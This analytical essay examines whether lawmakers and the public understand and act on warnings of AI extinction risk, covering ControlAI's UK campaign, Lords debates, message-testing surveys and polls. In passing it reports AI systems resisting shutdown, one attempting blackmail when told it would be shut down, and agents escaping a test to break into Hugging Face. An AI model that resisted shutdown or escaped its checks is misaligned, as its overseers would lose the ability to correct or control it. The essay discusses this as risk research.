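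In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how employers could learn something about ability from a university degree even if students learned nothing useful. Getting a degree takes able students less effort than it takes weak ones, so weak students don't find it worth getting. A degree that took everyone the same effort would not have this effect. Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's statement risk some ridicule, and those who were only being polite have no reason to take that risk, so a signature helps to show that a lawmaker is sincere. But the risk is no greater for a sincere lawmaker who did not understand the briefing than for one who did, so a signature can't show whether a sincere lawmaker understood it.

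Signing also became less risky as the list grew. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, García Martínez writes, supporters were introducing their colleagues, and MPs who saw people they trusted taking part found it easier to join. By May 2026, lgonza and the other assessor estimated that about 48.5 percent of lawmakers who had not already given their support signed after a meeting. If that rate covers all 160 meetings and one in three of the first 70 lawmakers signed, the rate in the later meetings must have been about 60 percent. ControlAI's staff may have become better at explaining, and the news was certainly getting more alarming. But later signers also risked less ridicule, so an observer can infer less from their signatures.

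Some of the signatories signed before being briefed. The 48.5 percent figure excludes lawmakers who signed by email or before their meeting began. If each of the 160 meetings was with one lawmaker who had not yet signed, about 78 lawmakers would have signed after a briefing. The other 47 of the 125 signatories, more than a third, would have signed without one. They could have understood the argument from other sources, but their signatures can't be evidence of what they learned from a briefing.

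The assessment does not address any of this, because it was designed to compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. It counts signatures and lists the debates and amendments that followed, but nobody asked the signatories to explain anything. It finds that ControlAI recruited lawmakers unusually fast. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that the assessors consider its closest equivalent, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in sixteen months, or about 94 a year. The assessment is also not independent. The assessors disclose that Torchbearer Community works with ControlAI, that some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, and that ControlAI could comment on the draft.

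### Relying on the experts

A supporter of the campaign could reply that this is too much to expect of lawmakers. They vote on vaccines, nuclear reactors and pension funds without being able to reproduce the calculations, and nobody thinks worse of them for taking advice. By Newman's standard, a peer who says "I cannot judge this myself, but these people can" is honest.

Whether it is also wise depends on the experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: how each side argues, how many other experts agree with each side, what people who assess expertise think of them, whether they have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

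The list of signatories does only moderately well on these tests. It shows that many eminent people are worried, but not what share of the field they make up, and Yann LeCun, who has comparable credentials, puts the risk below 1 percent. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions correctly. On interests, lawmakers sometimes object that company heads exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares. Such sacrifices are good evidence that these people mean what they say.

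A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that the danger is serious enough for Parliament to examine, which justifies signing a statement as mild as this one. That conclusion does not help much with choosing a policy, because the people on the list disagree about policy, and some of them run the companies that a ban would stop.

The campaign's other reply is that politicians cannot rely on experts for long. García Martínez points out that supporters have to explain their position to constituents and colleagues in their own words, and can hardly justify it by saying that they liked the people who briefed them and found the pitch compelling. If so, their later statements should show whether they understand the argument.

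### Two debates in the House of Lords

The Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. Lord Fairfax opened the 8 January debate by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record. Three weeks later Lord Hunt, who was asking for an international moratorium on superintelligence, also thanked the group (Hansard, 2026). The table covers seven speakers who wanted the government to act. Two of them, Lady Foster and Lord Goldsmith, later signed the letter supporting Sobel's bill.

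| Speaker | Main reasons given for the danger | Bearing on the five-step argument |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax | Warnings from MI5's head and company leaders; the machines would not let people pull the plug | Asserts step four |
| Lady Foster | AI is grown, so even its developers do not understand it | Part of step two |
| Lord Goldsmith | Eminent signatories; a system that tried blackmail when told it would be shut down | An example for step three |
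| Lady Cass | Company executives are worried | None |
| Lord Hunt | Warnings from a company head and the AI Security Institute; companies are racing | Step one |
| Lord Strasburger | A system learns that resources and protection from shutdown help it reach its goals | Explains step three |
| The Bishop of Hereford | Intelligence without wisdom or love can do great harm | Resembles step two |

Most of these speeches rely heavily on authority. Cass said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried." She had dropped some of her quotations because earlier speakers had used them. Fairfax cited the film *Ex Machina* to support his point about the plug.

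Foster's line about AI being grown is the phrase that ControlAI recommends. She added "I understand" and concluded that nobody understands these systems, which is true but incomplete. Her statement would earn one point of two on the sample test set out earlier, because it doesn't explain why developers can't be sure of a system's goals. But she also said that trusting companies to have the best of intentions is not an appropriate strategy, a point that the parliamentarian who put his faith in company boards had missed.

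Strasburger came closest to stating the argument. He explained why a system might resist shutdown, and he said it might eliminate people if it decided they were an obstacle, which involves no hatred. He made one slip when he described misaligned systems as ones whose goals "have been changed", because under step two the goals may never have been right. The slip is mildly encouraging, since someone reading out a campaign's briefing note would be less likely to make it.

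The Bishop quoted Thomas Aquinas on great minds being capable of great vices, and doubted that anyone could capture love in an algorithm. He wanted a moratorium until developers can build virtues such as love into machines and shut them down safely. His argument plainly did not come from a pitch about neural networks, but it leads to two of the conditions that the five-step argument depends on, good goals and a working off switch.

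Several speakers handled the practical consequences better than the steps of the argument. Goldsmith noted that the most advanced systems depend on scarce chips and huge data centres, which would give governments a means of control before anyone builds a superintelligence. Hunt borrowed Lady Harding's example of the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. If the argument is right, AI would also need rules made before the technology they govern. So the three levels don't always come in order. Lawmakers are used to making rules, and some may grasp what a rule would have to do while taking the reasons for it on trust.

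In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. If step four is right, such a switch works only on systems too weak to prevent its use. He seems to have noticed this, because in a later article for PoliticsHome he called the power necessary but "not without its limits", and asked what could be done about systems more capable than the country's best safety engineers. When he introduced his bill, he told the Commons that superintelligence would resist attempts to shut it down, but he did not explain why in the passages that Out-Law quotes.

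These speeches are at best a rough test of understanding. The advisory limit in the second debate was four minutes, and in that time a politician will tend to cite a famous name rather than explain how AI is trained. Speakers who leave out the steps of the argument may still know them well. ControlAI also helped at least one speaker prepare, so a good explanation may not be the speaker's own. And lawmakers who volunteer for a debate are probably better informed than those who only signed.

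ControlAI could learn more with little effort by borrowing from teach-back. A month after signing, a supporter could reply, without help from staff or campaigners, to a constituent who writes to ask why a machine would resist being switched off. Someone who knows the argument would then score the reply.

The same exercise would give a fairer picture of lawmakers who declined. In the second debate Lord Tarassenko distinguished narrow systems from general ones, described how four leading figures disagree about how near superintelligence is, and said that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on whether the law should require companies to submit their models for safety testing. ControlAI's figures do not separately count peers like him, who have weighed the danger and want a different remedy.

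## Tests of which messages about AI risk move people

Campaigners can raise extinction with a lawmaker and use the rest of the meeting to explain it, but they may get only one sentence with the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that this sentence should not be about extinction, because messages about jobs and children are more likely to make people act.

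The authors are communicators with a stake in the question, because organisations like theirs gain if others conclude that AI risk needs professional messaging. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make the public more aware of AI's risks. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. But they have no obvious motive to play down the risk of extinction, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

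### Eighteen messages in competition

Researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI risk would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

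Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and seldom as the worst, and zero if they pick it equally often as best and worst. The method leaves little room for acquiescence bias, because participants can't approve of every message. It also produces a lot of data. Each participant saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

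Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did very well, and the three on that theme varied least in score. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were modestly persuasive. Participants were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

The paper's abstract states that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

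A ranking also can't show whether a message works. One theme would come last whether all 18 messages persuaded half the country to sign a petition or none persuaded anybody. Grace and Young could compare their arguments with an irrelevant text about music, but this survey had no such control. Its results support only the claim that these three messages about existential risk were less compelling than most of the others, which is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

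Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average is zero. Three other messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

Participants also didn't have to sign anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So a message about jobs could come first in the test and still lead few people to write to Congress.

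People also report similar levels of concern about each theme, and a gap between the themes appeared only when people had to choose between messages. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. The paper cites other polls in which around 60 percent were concerned about loss of control.

### Three proposed barriers

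Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their view of the world. In an early experiment, published in 1989, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 judges in Tucson, Arizona, to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first written about their own death set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others.

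That is a large difference, but it concerns how harshly the judges treated someone who had broken a moral rule, not whether people ignore a warning because it mentions death. The theory itself is also in doubt. Another of its classic findings is that thoughts of death make Americans favour a writer who praises their country over one who criticises it. Many Labs 4, a project published in 2022, tried to repeat that finding in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and failed.

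The message test also fits this explanation rather badly. Weapons of mass destruction are an obvious reminder of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. When focus group participants talked about children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. A defender of the theory could say that people find it easier to think about someone else's death than their own, but mentioning death was evidently not enough to put people off.

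There is stronger evidence for exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series such as a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the index would be about 22,000. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve their answers.

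AI progress is a close parallel. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a system can manage one-hour tasks now, its successors would manage 8-hour tasks after a year and 64-hour tasks after two. Someone who instead assumes that the length grows by one hour every four months would expect 4 hours after a year, which is half the right figure, and 7 hours after two, which is about a ninth of it.

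The doubling time is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 but about 196 days for the period since 2019. At those rates, one hour would grow to between about 4 and 17 hours in one year, and to between 13 and almost 300 hours in two. In May 2026 METR added that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Growth could also slow, and someone who expects 7 hours because they have a reason to think it will is not showing the bias.

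None of the five steps of the argument depends on how fast AI improves. A person who expects 7 hours could follow them all and still think the danger is far off, which would make the message less urgent but no harder to understand.

The third barrier is the lack of a link to one's own life. The research behind it was about memory. In an experiment published in 1977, people remembered adjectives better if they had first considered whether each one described them. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding a long way, from remembering words to caring about dangers, although the idea is plausible. They use it to explain an awkward exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion even though it was about nuclear war. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many of the older ones had lived through the Second World War.

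If that is right, a real event could lower the barrier for AI, and some evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests that one did. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to a script about AI risk as they listened. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The risk now seemed believable, whereas in July it had sounded like scaremongering.

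Engagious calls the effect sizable but does not report any scores or how many people took part. The August script differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films, including *Terminator* and *2001*, so some may have ended up picturing the danger as the films show it.

### What people do with a warning

Experiments in which people read about existential risk and then answer questions don't support the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it.

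*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's existing harms, such as bias and misinformation. Each group read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups.

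The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and by convention researchers look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they were testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
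|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
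| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by a point while the rest stay the same. That is a small effect, but the readers saw only five headlines.

Only one of the ten figures suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a slight change in the other direction. The results show no consistent distraction but can't exclude a small one, so the article's title is a little too firm. In the first experiment, reading about extinction even made people think AI more capable of causing present harms,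 perhaps because it made AI seem more dangerous in general.

These effects are on individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't show whether talk of extinction diverts money, expertise or regulators' attention. A minister with only one bill to introduce has to choose between dangers, even if voters can worry about several at once.

In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested how people respond to warnings about AI that differ in tone. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three articles explained that AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. One dwelt on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

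The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Among its readers, 9 percent rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If each group had 300 people, the difference of 7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

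All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful one, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, although their belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. Fear mattered more when Roniger asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, which is also popular in some polls. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. Both the frightening and the hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

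Maskell (2022) reports a similar pattern for climate change, where frightening messages work best when they also give people some sense of control, and it is the sense of control that leads to action. But Roniger did not randomly assign anyone to believe that regulation works, so people who already like regulation may simply think it more likely to succeed. She calls her work "highly imperfect" and says that she tested too many things. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results.

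### Not understood, avoided or disbelieved

Suppose that three people in the Seismic survey pick a message about extinction as the least compelling. A shopkeeper thinks it sounds like the plot of a film and has no idea why anyone would believe it. A bus driver grasps it immediately, feels sick and dismisses it so that he can stop thinking about it. The security engineer understands the argument as well as its author does, but rejects step four. Their answers would look the same in the results, but the shopkeeper needs an explanation, the bus driver needs some reason for hope, and the engineer needs better evidence about whether people can control AI systems.

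A fourth person may believe the message but think a petition would be useless against such a danger. A survey about willingness to act would count her with the others.

The Seismic test can't exclude any of these explanations, because participants only chose between messages. Nobody asked them what a message meant, whether they believed it or how it made them feel.

The reading experiments rule out the idea that everyone shuts out reminders of human extinction. If everyone did, warnings of it would have no effect or would backfire, but Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised people's ratings, and Roniger's most frightening article raised them most. However, the participants had agreed to read the material and answer questions about it, so someone who always turns off the radio when the subject comes up could have responded like everyone else.

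Some people seem to disbelieve the message. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment thought existential harm less likely than present harms, and the conservatives in the July focus groups were unmoved by what company heads said. Roniger's readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which limited its effect. Disbelief and avoidance are hard to tell apart here, because a person upset by an article may cope by deciding that it is exaggerated, and would then rate its credibility as low as someone who had calmly found a flaw in it.

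None of the studies can rule out that people failed to understand the risk, and one result hints that they did. In the third experiment, people rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of present harms, if each occurred. Anyone who has grasped what extinction is should find it worse than misinformation. The scale may be partly to blame, because someone who rates misinformation 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher. The ratings could also reflect the numbing that Slovic describes, or people may not have pictured extinction at all.

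People who raised their ratings may not have understood the warning either. Some may have deferred to it, like the schoolteacher's husband in the Harvard example.

Longer explanations might do better than slogans. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 52 percent said afterwards that they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson based the article on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a huge company must hire an adult to run it and can't tell honest applicants from schemers who behave well until they have the job. The analogy represents step two of the argument fairly well. But participants rated their own change in concern, and Wilson didn't ask them how the analogy applied to AI.

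A simple study could separate these explanations. Researchers could show each person one message, then ask them to explain why someone might believe it, how likely they think it is, and whether they want to sign a real petition. The shopkeeper would be unable to explain it, while the engineer would explain it well but give a low probability. If people explained it well, gave a high probability and still declined to sign, the researchers could ask whether they thought signing would help. Those who said yes would be the most likely to have avoided the subject.

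### Whether to lead with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to win support with concerns that people already have, then turn that support into rules that also cover the worst dangers, including extinction. They think politicians will not stand up to the technology companies unless voters treat AI as an important issue. They compare AI with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply grew into a single political cause.

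The focus groups lend the plan some support. In the first round, participants backed six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis and government testing of AI systems for risks. A campaigner who wants only these policies may therefore not need to persuade anyone that humanity could die out. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general.

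But such support may not extend beyond the harm that inspired it. A father who joins a campaign after reading about a teenager's suicide might be satisfied once companies introduce age checks and send alerts to parents. If nobody has explained to him why superintelligence might need limits, he has no reason to ask for them. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stop at parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with catastrophe.

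The rules they hope for are also less suited to preventing extinction than they suggest. They list testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency with protection for whistleblowers. If the argument is right, testing before release comes too late, as it did in the civil servant's advice to her minister. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harms it would have to pay for, but after extinction nobody would be alive to sue. Audits would help if the auditors could look at a system before and during its training. Protection for whistleblowers would help most, since employees are likely to see trouble first. Probably the best argument for the plan is that a government that already had inspectors and reporting rules could extend them to training more quickly than one starting from nothing, though someone would still have to persuade it to do so.

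Leading with extinction can also get results. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, politicians from both parties responded immediately, according to Fortune (2026). Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". This doesn't refute a survey from October 2025, because the response came from politicians rather than a public movement and followed a summer of alarming incidents. But the survey is also a poor guide to how people would respond to the same messages a year later.

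Campaigners can combine the two approaches. The script that worked in August began with jobs, children and privacy, then moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and finally to catastrophe and the policies. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that people will not stop caring about present harms when campaigners go on to talk about extinction. For the Seismic plan, it matters more whether concern about present harms leads people to worry about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's public data could provide a first answer, because one of their groups read only about present harms.

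## Stated beliefs about extinction and how people act on them

In an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 percent said AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 85 percent of those who had used a chatbot had found them helpful (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, considers the two figures together and asks what effect the belief can have on people who hold it and carry on as before.

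The two figures are percentages of different groups. Only 58 percent of the sample had ever used a chatbot, so the people who found one helpful made up about 49 percent of all adults. Groups of 53 and 49 percent could overlap by as little as 2 percent of the sample. The real overlap is surely larger, but the published totals don't show its size.

People in the overlap aren't necessarily contradicting themselves either. Asking a chatbot to plan a holiday does next to nothing to bring superintelligence closer, although paying for a subscription gives the chatbot's maker a little money. Soares told his Harvard audience that people could keep their chatbots.

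In the same poll, YouGov got more puzzling answers when it asked how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction about AI | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| It will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% |
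| It will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| It will become advanced enough to help with problems like curing cancer | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| It will destroy humanity (total affected by rounding) | 20% | 34% | 53% |

At least 24 percent of the sample must have called both the second and third predictions likely (63 + 61 − 100), though the two are hard to reconcile. A machine no cleverer than people might still escape their control, but in the second prediction people lose control because of the machine's intellect. Many people probably judged each prediction by itself and found it plausible enough.

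YouGov also asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, and 47 percent chose "mostly negative". So at least 6 percent of the sample thought AI likely to destroy humanity but did not call its effect on humanity mostly negative. Only 32 percent expected a mostly negative effect on their own lives, so at least 21 percent thought AI likely to destroy humanity but did not expect it to be mostly bad for them. Some of these people may have expected the destruction to happen after their deaths, because the question about it set no deadline. People who expect extinction centuries from now have little reason to act on that belief today.

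### Votes, marches and a resignation

American voters could act on such fears in the November 2026 midterm elections, after months of alarming news about AI. In its exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that the economy was the top issue, followed by the state of democracy. About nine in ten voters said the cost of living was a major factor, and about as many said corruption was.

More than half of voters in an exit poll called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one built nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The poll suggests that AI mattered to voters mainly because of data centres, which is weak evidence of concern about extinction. A data centre can raise electricity bills and spoil a view. Moving it two counties away would solve both problems for the voter without reducing any danger from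 superintelligence. A pollster could learn more by asking whether voters would object to the same building somewhere else.

SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026, past the offices of several AI companies. PauseAI, one of the two groups behind the march, described it as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The turnout was tiny for a city of nine million, but a British march in February can't show how Americans responded to warnings in September. Marching is also a demanding test of whether people act on their beliefs, because it takes more conviction than writing to a legislator or giving ten dollars. Unlike a vote, a letter or a donation can be about one subject only.

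The blog post also points out that AI was missing from Gallup's March survey of Americans' worries. By its own account, Gallup measured sixteen categories and AI was not one of them, so respondents could not have chosen it.

The 12 October post sums up the weeks after the September warnings as "Nothing happened." About a month had passed, and political movements rarely form that quickly. The post also mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had drawn up a bill to ban superintelligence.

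The people who gave the warnings knew the argument far better than most voters, but they did not all act alike. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed in public that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger did not resign, presumably because he thinks he can do more good inside the company, while Coxon evidently thought otherwise. Whether someone resigns is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they understand the danger.

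### A researcher who did not feel it

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report on the subject, described how he had accepted much of the argument for years without feeling it. At a picnic in 2013, someone from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, mentioned the danger to him. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, decided that the argument deserved to be taken seriously, and went to work at the institute.

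Carlsmith's assent to the risk from AI was, in Newman's terms, notional. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured charred cities, but he had no such image for AI. He asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing people, and the colleague said "whirling knives".

At first Carlsmith regarded his lack of feeling as a possible warning, because a person's gut sometimes notices a flaw that their reasoning has missed. He came to trust his gut less after noticing what changed his feelings. He felt a jolt of alarm when a new generation of chatbots appeared, although they roughly matched the rapid progress he had expected. In April 2023, researchers published a simulated village of 25 artificial characters, who organised a Valentine's Day party, and he suddenly felt more inclined to believe that humans might be living in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations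 were coming, and he had not doubted it.

If a person's feelings jump at news they were already expecting, their earlier calm had left out something they knew.

### The averaging rule

Carlsmith's remedy is a rule of probability under which the probability someone gives today must equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely they are to give each one.

Suppose a woman says the chance of catastrophe from AI is 10 percent. She also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will soon see evidence that would raise her estimate to 30 percent, perhaps an AI system resisting shutdown outside a test. Out of 100 equally likely futures, she would see the evidence in 50, and she would then expect 15 of those 50 to end in catastrophe. Even if none of the other 50 did, the total would be 15 in 100, which is higher than the 10 percent she stated.

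So she cannot consistently say 10 percent. She can raise her estimate to at least 15 percent. If she keeps it at 10, she has to say either that the evidence is less likely to appear than she thought, with at most a one in three chance, or that seeing it should raise her estimate to no more than 20 percent.

It follows that nobody should think their probability has more than a 50 percent chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10 percent chance of ever growing tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at one in five million should be at least 99.99 percent sure that no evidence will ever raise their estimate to one in 500. The same limit applies to people who are almost sure of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 99.99 percent should see at most a 1 percent chance of their estimate ever falling to 99 percent.

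Carlsmith shows how someone can break the rule when their gut feelings lag behind. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote, will be frighteningly clever. In advance, they put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if it is and 10 percent if it is not, which gives an overall figure of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10, or 18 percent. Then the model arrives, it is as clever as they expected, and they find themselves putting the chance at 50 percent. Had they foreseen this reaction and trusted it, their original figure would have been 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent.

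The mistake could cost them money, if anyone could collect on a bet about the end of the world. Before the model appears, they expect that a ticket paying $100 in a catastrophe would be worth $20 to them if the model proved frightening, so they would agree to sell it for $30 in that case. If the model does prove frightening, the ticket is worth $50 to them, but they have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith made this kind of mistake in print in 2021, when he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then at 65 percent. Together, these estimates implied that he would be about 92 percent confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe if such systems existed. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

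The rule allows people to predict that they will become more worried. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, who ran the survey of 500 Americans, with this example. You are in a boat on a river, and you are 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall ahead. If there is, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8 percent. A mile downstream, there will be a sign reading "No waterfall" if there isn't one. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will rise to 10 percent. But there is a 20 percent chance that you will see the sign and your risk will fall to zero, so the average is still 8 percent.

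Someone who gives a low figure now and expects to be a little more worried in 2030 may therefore be consistent. Many of the people who told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a threat "yet" may have been in this position. The rule doesn't apply to those who only meant that nobody needs to act this year. But if they expect the systems to improve and would give a high probability once that happens, their answer today should already include much of that probability.

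The rule also assumes that a person trusts their later judgement. Carlsmith's exception is someone afraid of flying who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They have no reason to raise their estimate beforehand, because their fear on board is not evidence that the plane will crash. On AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. But a person who expects a film about robots to terrify them could reasonably decide in advance to ignore that fear.

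A pollster could apply the rule by asking people how likely they are to become much more worried in the next five years, and what probability they would then give. The pollster would need to interpret the answers leniently, because many people have no settled estimate, and even Carlsmith reports that his level of worry varies from day to day.

### Numbers that were never beliefs

The simplest explanation of inaction is that the people who said "likely" did not believe it. A real belief should affect a person's answers to closely related questions, but in the YouGov poll the stated belief often did not. Respondents also had no "not sure" option for the five predictions. YouGov did offer one in the question about AI's effect on humanity, and 13 percent chose it. Some of them must have called the destruction of humanity likely or unlikely because they had to choose an answer.

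That can explain only part of the 53 percent, though. One in five adults called it "very likely", and most people who called it likely could also have been among the 47 percent who expected AI to be mostly bad for humanity. It doesn't explain Carlsmith's estimate at all, because he had spent years on the question and could explain how he reached his number.

### One letter among millions

A person may believe the prediction and see that nothing they do will make much difference to it. Suppose, for illustration, that one letter to a member of Congress lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the letter saves eight lives on average, so a writer who cares equally about everyone should find time for it. A writer who cares only about herself and four relatives would save, on average, one of those five lives for every 200 million letters, so she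 has little reason to write one even if she understands the argument completely.

In a large group, each member gains from a shared benefit whether or not they help provide it, so most leave the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in 1965 in *The Logic of Collective Action*. If this is what keeps people from acting on AI risk, they should be more willing to support rules that bind everyone than to volunteer. The polls of September 2026 fit that fairly well, since far more people favoured a pause than could have been campaigning for one.

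But the same reasoning applies to every other cause. One vote is no more likely to change the price of groceries than to stop superintelligence, yet voters treat the economy as their top issue. Telling a pollster that AI is among one's main concerns takes no effort, and hardly any of Jain's voters who expected extinction did so. Olson's problem helps to explain why most people never protest about anything, but not why AI ranks below so many other issues.

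### Arguments that people cannot refute

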